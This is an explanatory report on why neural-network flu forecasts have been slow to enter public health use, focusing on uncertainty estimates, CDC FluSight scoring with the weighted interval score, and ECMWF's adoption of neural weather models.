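# Neural network disease forecasts in public health: slow adoption and missing uncertainty estimates

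## What a disease forecast contains and how its uncertainty is scored

An infectious disease forecast is a numerical estimate of illness that has not yet been counted, based on the counts so far. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has invited researchers to forecast influenza almost every winter since 2013, in a challenge now called FluSight. Teams from universities, companies and government submit new forecasts each week of the season, and CDC counted roughly 30 teams a week in 2025–26. The agency combines these into a single ensemble forecast, which helps it anticipate rises in hospital admissions and can inform its advice to health care providers on antiviral drugs, staff and beds.

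Neural networks, models that learn patterns by adjusting many numerical weights until their output fits past data, have played a small part in this. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) credits them with strong forecasting results on benchmarks from finance to hydrology, while older kinds of model remain widely used for flu. Morris, Hayes and colleagues (2023), a group at University College London that builds flu-forecasting networks, write in *Neural network models for influenza forecasting with associated uncertainty* that the use of networks on epidemics has been "limited, in part, because estimating uncertainty with NNs can be challenging". Morris's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks* (2024), repeats that cautious wording in its introduction, but its next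 chapter calls the difficulty "a key reason" that networks are not more common in the field.

When a forecast shows an unexpected surge, an agency might intervene if the range is narrow but ignore the forecast if the range is wide. Without a range, officials cannot tell which situation they are in. However, this explanation comes from people whose own work fills the gap they describe, and the gap may not be specific to neural networks. *Deep Generative Spatiotemporal Engression for Probabilistic Forecasting of Epidemics* (2026) makes much the same criticism of epidemic models in general. "Use" is also ambiguous, because an agency may rely on a neural forecast directly, or the forecast may go into an ensemble with twenty others without any official ever looking at it alone.

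### What teams forecast, and with what

Until the pandemic, forecasts usually predicted the ILI rate, the percentage of outpatient visits that are for influenza-like illness. CDC defines influenza-like illness as a fever of at least 37.8°C with a cough or sore throat and no known cause other than flu. More than 2,000 health care providers report their figures every week, and the national rate weights each state by its population. The figures can arrive up to two weeks late. They also include patients who have something other than flu, which became a serious problem once COVID-19 was circulating and had changed how people sought care.

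In the 2021–22 season, FluSight switched to forecasting the weekly number of patients admitted to hospital with laboratory-confirmed influenza. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) describes forecasts for one, two, three and four weeks ahead, for the country, each state, Washington D.C. and Puerto Rico. CDC has since added forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due to flu. For the public, CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) gives expected admissions in each state for the current week and the next two.

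Three families of model produce these numbers. A mechanistic model simulates transmission. The standard version sorts a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people and moves them from group to group, with new infections rising as infected people meet susceptible ones. Because the rules are explicit, a modeller can change them to represent a school closure, or start forecasting a new disease with very little data. But the rules are simplified, and the basic version assumes that everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else.

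Statistical models make predictions from patterns in past counts, without modeling the biology. The best known, ARIMA, predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent errors. This works when the future resembles the past and there is plenty of past data.

A neural model makes its predictions with a neural network. Like a statistical model, it learns from past data without any theory of transmission, but it can fit much more complicated patterns and easily takes extra inputs, such as how often people search the web for flu symptoms. Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, classify neural networks as statistical models, which is defensible. This report separates them because the claim it examines is about neural networks. The categories also overlap, and the survey *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) has a separate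 chapter for hybrid models.

CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* sorts models by keywords in the teams' descriptions. It applies the label "AI/ML" (artificial intelligence or machine learning) to descriptions that mention "neural" or "deep", but also to those that mention "random forest" or even "Bayesian", so a count of AI/ML models can include models that are not neural networks. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) found that no family of models consistently forecast best over ten seasons.

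### Why an ordinary network returns one number

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and usually passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The next layer does the same to the results. If the inputs are a state's admissions for the last ten weeks and the final layer has one unit, the network outputs one number, a point forecast. To train the network, a program squares the difference between the forecast and the actual number, averages the squares over many past weeks, and adjusts the weights to lower that average.

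The squaring determines which number comes out. Say that weeks resembling this one led to 300 admissions half the time and to 700 the other half. If the network outputs g, its average squared error is ½(300 − g)² + ½(700 − g)², which is smallest at g = 500. Now say that similar weeks led to either 490 or 510. The best output is 500 again. A hospital would want to prepare quite differently in these two situations, and the network's output is identical in both. (In the 300-or-700 case it is also a number that never occurs. Lauer and colleagues warn about this: a mean that sits between two peaks can lead officials to plan for a medium-sized outbreak when the real prospects are a small one or a large one.)

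Simpler models have the same problem, as Morris shows with a straight line. A least-squares fit to ten noisy points generated from y = 3x + 5 gives y = 2.23x + 4.74, and the two coefficients don't show how far off they might be. A formula gives that range for a line, but a neural network has so many weights and non-linear steps that the exact calculation is infeasible, so the modeller has to approximate it.

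The missing range should reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from noise in the data. For example, the ILI rate from a clinic network that sees few patients fluctuates, and the noise is larger in winter than in summer. Collecting more of the same data does not remove this uncertainty. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has learned the right parameters, and more data does reduce it. In Morris's example, the model uncertainty, as a standard deviation, was 0.44 inside the region where the ten training points lay, and it fell to 0.14 with a hundred points. Far outside that region, at x = 10, the ten-point fit had a model uncertainty of 4.85, more than four times the noise in the data. A flu season unlike any in the training set is likewise far outside the data the model learned from.

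Data uncertainty is fairly cheap to add to a network. The modeller gives the final layer two units, one for a mean ŷ and one for a standard deviation σ, and replaces the squared error with

$$\frac{(y-\hat{y})^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

where y is the observed value. A larger σ shrinks the left-hand term and raises the right-hand one, so training settles on a σ about as large as the errors usually are for inputs of that kind. Nobody has to supply the "true" σ. Model uncertainty takes more work, for instance a probability distribution over the weights themselves, as in a Bayesian neural network. So "challenging" is a fair word for model uncertainty and rather a strong one for data uncertainty.

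### Quantiles, intervals and whether to believe them

A probabilistic forecast gives probabilities for a range of outcomes, and in this field it usually takes the form of quantiles. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated probability of staying below, according to the forecast. If the 95% quantile for next week's admissions is 700, the forecast gives a 95% chance of fewer than 700 admissions. The 50% quantile is the median. The 5% and 95% quantiles are the ends of a 90% prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome nine times in ten. FluSight's format has 23 quantiles, which make up a median and 11 intervals nested around it.

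Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, and it tests whether those intervals are accurate. For 90% intervals, coverage should be about 90%. Forecasts are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and overconfident when their intervals are too narrow and coverage falls short.

In 2021–22, an ensemble from the University of Massachusetts had 50% intervals that contained 71% of outcomes, so they were too wide. A model called GH-Flusight had 95% intervals that contained 13% of outcomes, so they were far too narrow. Mathis and colleagues found almost every model overconfident to some degree.

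Coverage is an average, so it can hide weeks when the intervals perform badly. In 2022–23, the one-week-ahead 95% intervals from FluSight's ensemble contained 86% of outcomes over the season, but only 29% in the worst week, in late November, when admissions were rising sharply. The misses were concentrated in the weeks when planners would most want reliable intervals.

A forecaster can achieve good coverage with uninformative intervals. Giving an interval from zero to a billion in nine weeks out of ten, and a tiny one that misses the outcome in the tenth, would produce exactly 90% coverage. Forecasts therefore also need sharpness, which is the narrowness of the intervals regardless of the outcome. A useful forecast is as sharp as it can be while staying calibrated.

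### The weighted interval score

To put sharpness and calibration into one number, epidemic forecasters mostly use the weighted interval score, or WIS, which *EpiFlow* (2026) describes as the field's de facto standard. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out how it works. It starts from the score of a single interval. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, so that α is 0.1 for a 90% interval, and let y be what happened:

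$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\ \text{if } y<l,\ \ + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\ \text{if } y>u$$

The interval score is the width of the forecast interval (u − l) plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The penalty is the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval, multiplied by 2/α, which is 20 for a 90% interval. Lower scores are better.

The multiplier is set so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Raising the upper end of a 90% interval by one admission adds 1 penalty point for certain and removes 20 if the outcome lands above the interval. This is worthwhile as long as the chance of landing above is more than 1 in 20, so the forecaster should raise the upper end until it reaches the 95% quantile.

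The WIS combines K such intervals with the median m:

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

The weighted interval score (WIS) is in the units of the data, here admissions. For a point forecast, where every quantile is the same number, it equals the absolute error, so it can be used to compare forecasts with and without a range. With many intervals, the WIS approximates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is calculated from the full probability distribution and appears in many machine-learning papers.

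For example, forecasts A, B and C all have a median of 500 admissions. A and B each have one 90% interval (K = 1), which is 480–520 for A and 350–700 for B. C is a point forecast.

| Forecast | 90% interval | WIS if 640 occur | WIS if 505 occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480–520 | 128 | 3 |
| B | 350–700 | 58.3 | 13.3 |
| C | none | 140 | 5 |

A's interval is 40 wide and the outcome of 640 falls 120 outside it, so the interval score is 40 + 20 × 120 = 2,440. Multiplying by α/2 = 0.05 gives 122. Adding half the distance from the median, 70, gives 192, and dividing by 1.5 gives 128. B's interval contains the outcome, so only its width of 350 counts, which contributes 0.05 × 350 = 17.5. Adding 70 and dividing by 1.5 gives 58.3.

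A's narrow range scores better than B when the outcome lands between about 465 and 535, and worse otherwise. A gains about 10 points on B in a week with 505 admissions but loses about 70 in a week with 640, so one bad surprise cancels the gains from six or seven good weeks. When the outcome is above 520 or below 480, A's score is exactly 12 points better than C's, however big the miss. That difference is small for a miss of 140, so an overconfident interval that fails this badly scores little better than no interval.

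Before 2021 FluSight used the logarithmic score, which some of the neural network literature still reports. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Averaging it and undoing the logarithm gives a number between 0 and 1 known as skill, where higher is better. The score doesn't account for how far the forecast was from the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital beds, F with a mean of 60 and G, somewhat sharper, with a mean of 80, when the true number is 190. F gets the better logarithmic score because its wider spread gave slightly more probability to something as extreme as 190. G gets the better WIS because it was closer, 88.9 to F's 105.3 according to Bracher and colleagues' *Correction* (2022). Both were badly wrong, but a hospital that prepared for G's 95% quantile would have had 128 beds ready, compared with 118 for F's.

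### Compared with "same as last week"

A WIS of 40 is hard to interpret by itself because it would be excellent for Texas in January but very poor for Wyoming in May. Seasons also differ. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* reports that weekly US admissions peaked above 50,000 in 2024–25 and below 30,000 in each of the two previous seasons. Evaluators therefore compare each model with a simple baseline.

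FluSight's baseline, which uses no epidemiology, takes last week's admissions in a state as its median for every week ahead. For the spread, it collects all past week-to-week changes in that state, counts each as both a rise and a fall, and smooths the result, allowing no forecast values below zero. Relative WIS is a model's WIS divided by the baseline's, so a model that averages 40 where the baseline averages 50 gets 0.8, and anything below 1 beats the baseline. Teams skip some weeks and places, so in practice Mathis and colleagues compare models in pairs on the forecasts that both supplied, then rescale so that the baseline equals 1.

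Beating "same as last week" is harder than it sounds. Six of 23 models managed it in 2021–22 and 12 of 18 in 2022–23.

A model can have a good relative WIS and still give untrustworthy ranges. The best model of 2022–23, a mechanistic one from the MOBS team, had a relative WIS of 0.61, but its 95% intervals contained only 78% of outcomes. It scored well because its forecasts were close enough to the truth to make up for its overconfidence. That makes it useful for planning around a median forecast but less suited to deciding how many beds to stock for the worst case. Both numbers are needed to judge a claim that a model "handles uncertainty".

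Relative WIS also depends on whether forecasts are scored on raw counts or on their logarithms. On raw counts, a few large misses in big states around the peak dominate the total. On logarithms, being wrong by a factor of two weighs about the same in Wyoming as in Texas. The choice can change whether a model scores better or worse than the baseline. In 2022–23, the same forecasts from one Johns Hopkins mechanistic model had a relative WIS of 1.88 on raw counts and 0.82 on logarithms. Mathis and colleagues mainly reported raw-count scores for the two seasons to 2023, and CDC used logarithms for 2023–24, so the main figures from those two evaluations are not directly comparable.

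## Weather forecasting, where neural networks are in daily use

Missing uncertainty estimates don't necessarily keep neural networks out of public service. The first good neural weather models gave a single forecast with no uncertainty range, and a leading weather centre put a model of that kind into service four months before it had a version with a range.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) works for 35 countries and forecasts global weather up to 15 days ahead. Its established model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), is the weather counterpart of a mechanistic disease model. It starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere, which combines a recent short forecast with around 60 million observations (ECMWF, 2025). It then applies the laws of physics step by step on a grid with points 9 km apart.

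To get a range, ECMWF runs this model 50 times from slightly different starting states, with small random changes to the model as well. If 10 of the 50 runs produce a gale in Hamburg, the forecast gives a 20% chance of a gale there. Weather forecasters call the set of runs an ensemble and each run a member. (FluSight's ensemble instead combines the models of many teams.) ECMWF has used the technique for more than thirty years.

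### From research models to daily service

In late 2022 Huawei published a neural weather model called Pangu-Weather, and Google DeepMind published GraphCast. According to ECMWF's *Farewell to the external AI models*, the centre began running several such outside models as an experiment in 2023 and put their forecasts on its public charts. It was also building its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which began producing experimental forecasts in October 2023 (*AIFS*, 2024).

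AIFS Single, which produces one forecast at a time, became operational on 25 February 2025, meaning that its forecasts are openly available and supported around the clock. The meteorologist Andrew Charlton-Perez called it the first AI-based model to enter operations at a major weather centre (University of Reading, *ECMWF AI forecasts become operational*, 2025). ECMWF reported that it was better than the physics model on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Its 28 km grid is coarser than the physics model's.

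The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed on 1 July 2025 and produces 51 forecasts at a time. ECMWF (2025) again reported gains of up to 20%, this time over its physics-based ensemble, but still called that ensemble indispensable for fine detail.

ECMWF still runs both neural models and the physics model, and upgraded all three on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). AIFS Single and AIFS ENS now run four times a day, and ECMWF has stopped producing charts from the outside models. On 4 December 2026 it announced an experimental neural ensemble that forecasts six weeks ahead. According to *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), the ensemble matches the probabilistic skill of the physics ensemble in weeks two to six.

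### Why a single best forecast comes out blurred

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical first-generation model. The model predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, using 227 values at each of about a million grid points. It then repeats this step with its own predictions as input. Forty steps produce a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one specialised chip.

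Training minimised the squared error, so the best output is the average of the possible outcomes, as in the example of 300 or 700 hospital admissions. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and the town it hits will have winds of 30 metres per second while the other has 10. A forecast that picks one town is perfect half the time. The other half, it is off by 20 in both towns, for a total squared error of 800, so its average error is 400. A forecast of 20 in both towns is always off by 10 in each, for a total of 200. Training therefore pushes the network to forecast moderate wind in both towns and no storm in either, although one of them will certainly be hit.

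Forecast maps get blurrier further ahead because there are more possible outcomes to average over. The averaging also distorts quantities calculated from the map. For example, if a wind of 10 metres per second is equally likely to blow from the east or the west, the average wind is zero. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found in *GenCast* that wind speeds calculated from GraphCast's output were much too low on average.

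Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's best single physics forecast, on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time, and GraphCast had the smaller error on 90.3%. Squared error rewards blurring, so they also compared the two after blurring each as favourably as possible, and GraphCast had the smaller error on 88.0%. It also placed tropical cyclones more accurately from 18 hours to nearly five days ahead, and was better at predicting extreme heat five and ten days ahead, though HRES was better at 12 hours. Blurring mainly affects fine detail. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, found that a version of ECMWF's AIFS trained on squared error lost more small-scale detail the further ahead it forecast, and such detail matters for representing intense storms.

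Running such a model many times from slightly different starting states, as ECMWF does with its physics model, takes little computation but works badly as a way to get a range. In the GenCast preprint, an ensemble of this kind built from GraphCast beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on only 27% of targets and was consistently overconfident. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that smoothing makes the ensemble members too similar.

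### Drawing many futures from noise

GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, has a random element in the model itself. It is a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, explain how it makes a forecast:

1. GenCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and 12 hours ago.
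2. A program fills a global grid with random numbers. This noise will become the change in the weather over the next 12 hours.
3. A neural network, which also sees the two real states, estimates what the change would look like without the noise, and the program moves the grid part of the way there. After 20 rounds no noise is left.
4. Adding the finished change to the current state gives one possible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead.
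5. That state becomes the input, and the process repeats with fresh noise. Thirty repeats make a 15-day forecast.

The researchers trained the network by adding noise to real 12-hour changes from past weather and having it recover the originals. Each forecast run starts from different noise and produces a different possible future, and fifty runs make an ensemble.

This network is also trained on squared error, but that doesn't blur the final forecast because the network produces it in steps. In the storm example, its first estimate is the blurred average of the two towns. The random numbers shift the next estimate slightly towards one town, and later estimates move further that way until the storm is over that town at full strength. In another run, the storm ends up over the other town.

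Price and colleagues tested GenCast against ECMWF's physics ensemble on the weather of 2019, with 50 members each. They scored both with the CRPS, which the weighted interval score approximates. GenCast was significantly better on 97.2% of 1,320 targets, often by 10–30% for surface variables in the first few days. One to four days ahead, its average cyclone track was as accurate as one from a physics-ensemble forecast issued 12 hours later, which gives planners about half a day more notice.

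To check calibration, weather researchers divide the spread of an ensemble's forecasts by the typical error of their average. The ratio should be 1, and a lower ratio means the ensemble is overconfident. GenCast's ratio was usually slightly below 1, about as good as the physics ensemble's. The same team also built an ensemble by perturbing a single-forecast version of GenCast. Its ratio was well below 1, and the architecture did not cause this overconfidence, since GenCast shares it.

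These results are retrospective, and the 1,320 targets overlap heavily (a good temperature forecast at one height probably means a good one at the next height up). GenCast also started from a refined reconstruction of 2019's weather that no forecaster had at the time, although the team chose starting times that limited this advantage. The headline figure excludes precipitation because the team did not trust the data.

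AIFS ENS uses less computation than GenCast to produce varied forecasts. Lang and colleagues built a network that takes random numbers as an extra input and forecasts the next six hours in a single pass. A 15-day forecast therefore needs 60 passes per member, while GenCast needs 1,170 (39 for each of its 30 steps).

A network could simply learn to ignore the random numbers, and the training score has to prevent that. During training, the network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, from different random numbers, and the score compares them with the actual outcome y:

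$$\frac{|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|}{2}-\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{2}$$

The first term is the average error, and the second lowers the score when the forecasts disagree. Lower scores are better. In one of the two towns, the wind will be either 10 or 30. If both forecasts are 20, each is off by 10 and they agree, so the score is always 10. If each forecast is 10 or 30 at random, both are right a quarter of the time and score 0. Half the time they disagree, and the second term cancels the average error of 10, so the score is again 0. The remaining quarter of the time both are wrong and score 20. The varied forecasts therefore score 5 on average, which is better than 10.

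When one forecast is exactly right, the formula gives a score of 0 no matter how wrong the other is. Lang and colleagues fixed this by mixing in 5% of a version of the score that gives half as much credit for disagreement between the forecasts.

In tests on February to September 2024, AIFS ENS was 5–20% better than the physics ensemble for most variables above the surface. Lang and Magnusson later put the largest gain at 25%, but found the physics ensemble better for wind near the ground. In April 2025 a storm dropped up to 446 mm of rain in a day on the southern Alps. Both ensembles gave early warning that an extreme event was possible, but both underestimated the rainfall, and AIFS ENS underestimated it more. Two weeks later, AIFS ENS was closer than the physics ensemble to the observed temperatures in a French heatwave.

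Outside the tropics, the spread of AIFS ENS is too wide for a range of variables, whereas most disease forecasters make their spread too narrow. The likely cause is that AIFS ENS starts from the same perturbed states as the physics ensemble, and ECMWF chose the size of those perturbations for a model with larger errors.

A forecast's value depends on the decision it informs. In a standard model from the 1950s, a planner should prepare for an event whenever its probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss from being unprepared. If staging relief supplies for a heatwave costs a twentieth of the harm it would prevent, the planner should act on any probability above 5%. A single forecast of a warm but ordinary day gives the planner no probability to compare with that threshold. In this example, the GenCast preprint reports that GenCast's forecasts one day ahead were worth 1.9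 times as much as the physics ensemble's, on a scale where 0 is relying on historical frequencies and 1 is perfect foresight.

### Why the single forecast could go first

ECMWF put AIFS Single into service knowing that it lacked uncertainty estimates. Lam and colleagues had called the handling of uncertainty a "key limitation" of GraphCast in 2022, and ECMWF's announcement in February 2025 said that an ensemble version of AIFS was on the way. ECMWF adopted the neural forecast directly, making it available to users as a product of its own.

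The most plausible explanation is that the physics ensemble already gave users the range of possible outcomes. ECMWF's announcements do not give this as its reason, but it ran the two systems "side by side", described them as complementary and left users to choose. Users were also accustomed to this arrangement, because ECMWF had for years published a single forecast, HRES, next to its ensemble. It removed that duplication only in May 2026. Users who switched from HRES to AIFS Single got a better single forecast and could still get probabilities from the ensemble.

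A range borrowed from the physics ensemble fits AIFS only roughly, because that ensemble's spread is meant to match the physics model's errors, and AIFS makes smaller ones. ECMWF clearly did not consider this good enough for long. It said in July 2025 that there was "much more value to users" in the full range of scenarios. In *Changes*, its director-general, Rabier, called the neural ensemble an "essential step".

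Missing uncertainty estimates did not stop a weather centre from adopting the first neural model, but the centre had thirty years of probabilistic forecasts to fall back on. An agency whose only forecast was a neural point forecast would be in a much worse position, so the weather case is weak evidence about what such an agency would do.

### What weather had going for it

Weather forecasting had other advantages that have little to do with ranges, and the biggest is data. GraphCast learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which has a complete global map for every hour since 1959. Lam and colleagues used four maps a day from 1979 to 2017, or about 57,000 maps of 235 million numbers each. ERA5's successor will cover more than 75 years, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026). A flu forecaster, by comparison, has a few winters of weekly hospital admissions.

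That data depends heavily on the physics model, because ECMWF fills gaps in the observations with short physics forecasts. It estimates the starting state for each new AIFS forecast in the same way. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast from observations alone, which the centre is only now starting to do in real time.

This dependence caused trouble after AIFS Single went into service. An update to the physics system changed the soil moisture in the starting states, and the neural model began forecasting blobs of rain far from any weather system, which ECMWF (2026) called "rain pox". The network had learned a spurious link from soil moisture to rain, when the main effect is of rain on soil moisture, and ECMWF retrained it with less weight on soil moisture. ECMWF tested for such problems before the May 2026 upgrade. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report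 in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the new physics system raised the old AIFS's temperature errors by up to 20%, and that further training on data from the new system undid nearly all of the damage. It helped that ECMWF ran both systems and employed the people who could retrain the network.

Weather forecasters also find out quickly whether they were right. ECMWF's *Scorecard* for the 2026 upgrade compares two versions of AIFS Single on two forecasts a day from January to March, 180 starting times in all, each checked up to ten days ahead. A weekly disease forecast would need more than three years to collect as many. Weather forecasts are easy to compare because weather centres have long used the same scores and have pooled their ensemble forecasts in a shared archive for 20 years, as ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) describes. Price and colleagues took the physics ensemble's forecasts for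 their comparison from that archive.

Past data may be a less reliable guide to epidemics than to weather. People who read an epidemic forecast may stay at home or get vaccinated, which can make a good forecast turn out wrong, whereas a forecast does not change a storm's course. Immunity and virus strains also change over time, while the physics of the atmosphere stays the same. Lam and colleagues found that a version of GraphCast trained on data up to 2017 was still competitive with HRES in 2021, though adding more recent years improved it.

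Lower running costs gave weather centres another reason to adopt neural networks. A physics forecast needs a supercomputer, so a network that uses a thousandth of the energy is attractive even if it is no more accurate. Most flu models, by contrast, already need little computing power.

Good prediction intervals do not require physics or gridded maps. The 2018 M4 forecasting competition, organised by Spyros Makridakis and colleagues, covered 100,000 time series from fields such as business, economics and demography. Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing, an old statistical method that tracked the level and seasonality of each series, and a neural network that learned from all the series together how trends tend to continue. The hybrid's point forecasts were nearly 10% more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, a simple average of statistical methods, and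 its 95% prediction intervals were the best in the competition, containing close to 95% of the actual values. For the intervals, Smyl trained the network on a scaled form of the interval score, much as ECMWF trained AIFS ENS on the CRPS. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than the benchmark. In the next competition, M5, on Walmart sales, the winning methods relied mainly on gradient-boosted trees, a form of machine learning that does not use neural networks.

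## What the CDC's flu challenge asks for and what machine-learning papers report

Unlike ECMWF, which builds and runs its own weather models, the CDC mostly collects flu forecasts from outside teams through FluSight and decides what form they must take. It has asked for probabilities since the first challenge in 2013–14, so a neural network that returns one number does not qualify without modification. FluSight is therefore a good place to check how much a missing uncertainty range matters. Many machine-learning papers report results on flu, but they use a test that differs from FluSight in nearly every respect.

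### What a team sends in

CDC's rules for last season, *FluSight 2025-2026*, gave teams until 11 p.m. Eastern Time each Wednesday, from 19 November 2025 to 20 May 2026, to submit forecasts. CDC releases new hospital counts on Wednesdays, with data through the previous Saturday. In 2023–24 the release came at about noon, according to *Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024). If that timing still holds, a team has about eleven hours to fit its models, check the results and submit.

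The main target is still weekly flu hospital admissions, now for the current week and each of the next three. A complete weekly submission has 23 quantiles for each of 53 places and four weeks, or 4,876 numbers. Teams may skip places or weeks, but CDC leaves models that cover less than 75% of the targets out of its end-of-season evaluation.

Four further targets are optional. Teams can forecast the share of emergency department visits due to flu. CDC collects these forecasts partly so that it can switch its public forecasts to that measure if the hospital data or the hospital forecasts get worse. Teams can also give probabilities for five categories of change, from "large decrease" to "large increase", and forecast the week and height of the season's peak. Teams submit all four as quantiles or probabilities.

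In 2025–26 a team could also submit 100 simulated paths for each place, each covering all four weeks. Quantiles describe each week separately, so they do not show whether a high first week tends to come with a high third week. A hospital needs to know this to plan for the month's total admissions.

### Counts that change after the forecast

The newest count is often wrong, because some hospitals report late or correct their figures. Mathis and colleagues report in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* that 94% of updates to state-level weekly counts in the first season, and 83% in the second, changed the count by fewer than ten admissions. That is good for surveillance data, though a change of ten admissions matters more in Wyoming than in Texas.

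CDC scores forecasts against the final counts, which can differ from those first reported, so a forecast's range has to cover uncertainty about last week as well as next week. In the first week of the 2023–24 season, Ray and colleagues knew the latest figures were tentative, so they made one set of forecasts with the newest count and one without it, and submitted an equal mixture of the two. In December 2023 the data release for Massachusetts was incomplete, and CDC announced it would neither score nor publicise forecasts for the state that week.

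Germany's forecasting hub has a larger problem because all of its indicators change after publication. According to *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (2026), the hub's teams first estimated what the recent counts would be once all the reports were in, a step called "nowcasting", and then made their forecasts. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, but many models predicted a downturn in hospital admissions for severe respiratory infections in late January, and the actual downturn came in mid-February.

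Testing a model retrospectively on corrected figures gives it better information than teams have when they submit their forecasts on a Wednesday. A prospective evaluation, which scores forecasts submitted before the outcome was known, is therefore stronger evidence than a retrospective one.

### From dozens of forecasts to one

CDC builds its ensemble one quantile at a time. To forecast next week's admissions in Ohio, for example, it takes the median of every eligible model's 2.5% quantile, then does the same for the 5% quantile and so on through all 23, weighting the models equally. In the seasons that Mathis and colleagues studied, CDC left out forecasts that arrived late, were missing one or more quantiles, or came from teams that had asked not to be included.

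Because the ensemble uses the median, it hardly moves if one team's 97.5% quantile is 90,000 and the others are near 900. But the median can't correct a fault that most of the models share, and most of them are overconfident. In 2022–23, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 86% of observed values one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead.

The FluSight organisers also combined the 2023–24 forecasts with a linear pool, which averages the models' whole probability distributions with equal weight. Suppose one model puts nearly all its probability near 300 admissions and another puts nearly all of it near 700. Taking the median of each quantile produces a forecast concentrated near 500, where both models put almost no probability, while the linear pool gives an even chance of about 300 or about 700. Ray and colleagues report that the two ensembles scored about the same, with slightly better calibration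 for the pool. CDC used the quantile version in its official communications.

Those communications do include the range. In early December 2026, *美国本流感季感染病例已超460万例* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gave CDC's forecast of 10,900 to 41,400 new flu admissions in the week ending 12 December, with no central number. The latest count, for the week ending 21 November, was 13,682, so the forecast ranged from a modest fall to a tripling. A range that wide is of limited help to a hospital manager, but it fairly reflects what anyone could know three weeks ahead at the start of a season.

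Public agencies contribute forecasts to the ensemble as well as using it. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists the California Department of Public Health and CDC's own Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics as contributors, alongside university groups.

### What a forecast without a range would lose

A point forecast can't enter the ensemble because it lacks the required quantiles. A team could get round this by submitting the same number for all 23, but that could make the ensemble's interval narrower without good reason. For example, suppose four models give 95% intervals of 300–620, 340–700, 380–780 and 420–900 for a state's admissions. The median of the lower ends is 360 and the median of the upper ends is 740, so the ensemble's interval is 360–740. If a fifth team submits 500 at every quantile, the medians become 380 and 700, and the interval shrinks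 from 380 admissions wide to 320, although the fifth team supplied no evidence that the outcome was more certain. One such entry among thirty teams would do little harm, but ten would do a lot.

The score would also suffer. The weighted interval score of a point forecast is its absolute error, so the figures that Ray and colleagues published for 2023–24 show what each entry would have scored without its range. Their own model, Flusion, won that season with an average WIS of 29.6 admissions, against 48.5 for the "same as last week" baseline. Its medians were off by 45.6 admissions on average. Stripped of its range, then, the best model of the year would have had a relative WIS of about 0.94 instead of 0.61, and would have dropped from first to about fifteenth in a table of 30. CDC's ensemble would have scored 55.4 and lost to the baseline. (The baseline keeps its own range in this comparison,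 which is the point: a crude forecast with a range can beat a much better one without.)

A modeller can easily attach a range to a forecast by collecting the model's past errors and spreading them around each new prediction, much as the FluSight baseline does with past weekly changes. Ray and colleagues tried a version of this in the first week of 2023–24, with one extra model whose median came from machine learning and whose other quantiles came from past errors. They dropped it a week later because its intervals looked too wide. This probably happened because they had pooled errors from places and data sources with very different amounts of noise. FluSight's format excludes networks that give only one number. A determined team can add a range in an afternoon, but it takes longer to produce one that is right for both Wyoming and Texas.

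### Ten seasons of results

The longest record of how different types of model have performed comes from Hines and colleagues, who include members of the CDC team that runs FluSight. They sorted the models from ten seasons of submitted forecasts into statistical, mechanistic, machine-learning and hybrid types. Teams forecast the ILI rate in six of those seasons, from 2014–15 to 2019–20, and hospital admissions in the other four, from 2021–22 to 2024–25. Hines and colleagues scored the ILI seasons with the skill measure based on the logarithmic score, and the hospital seasons with relative WIS on log-transformed counts. They compared the types with a test based on the ranks of the scores, so one very poor entry could not decide the result.

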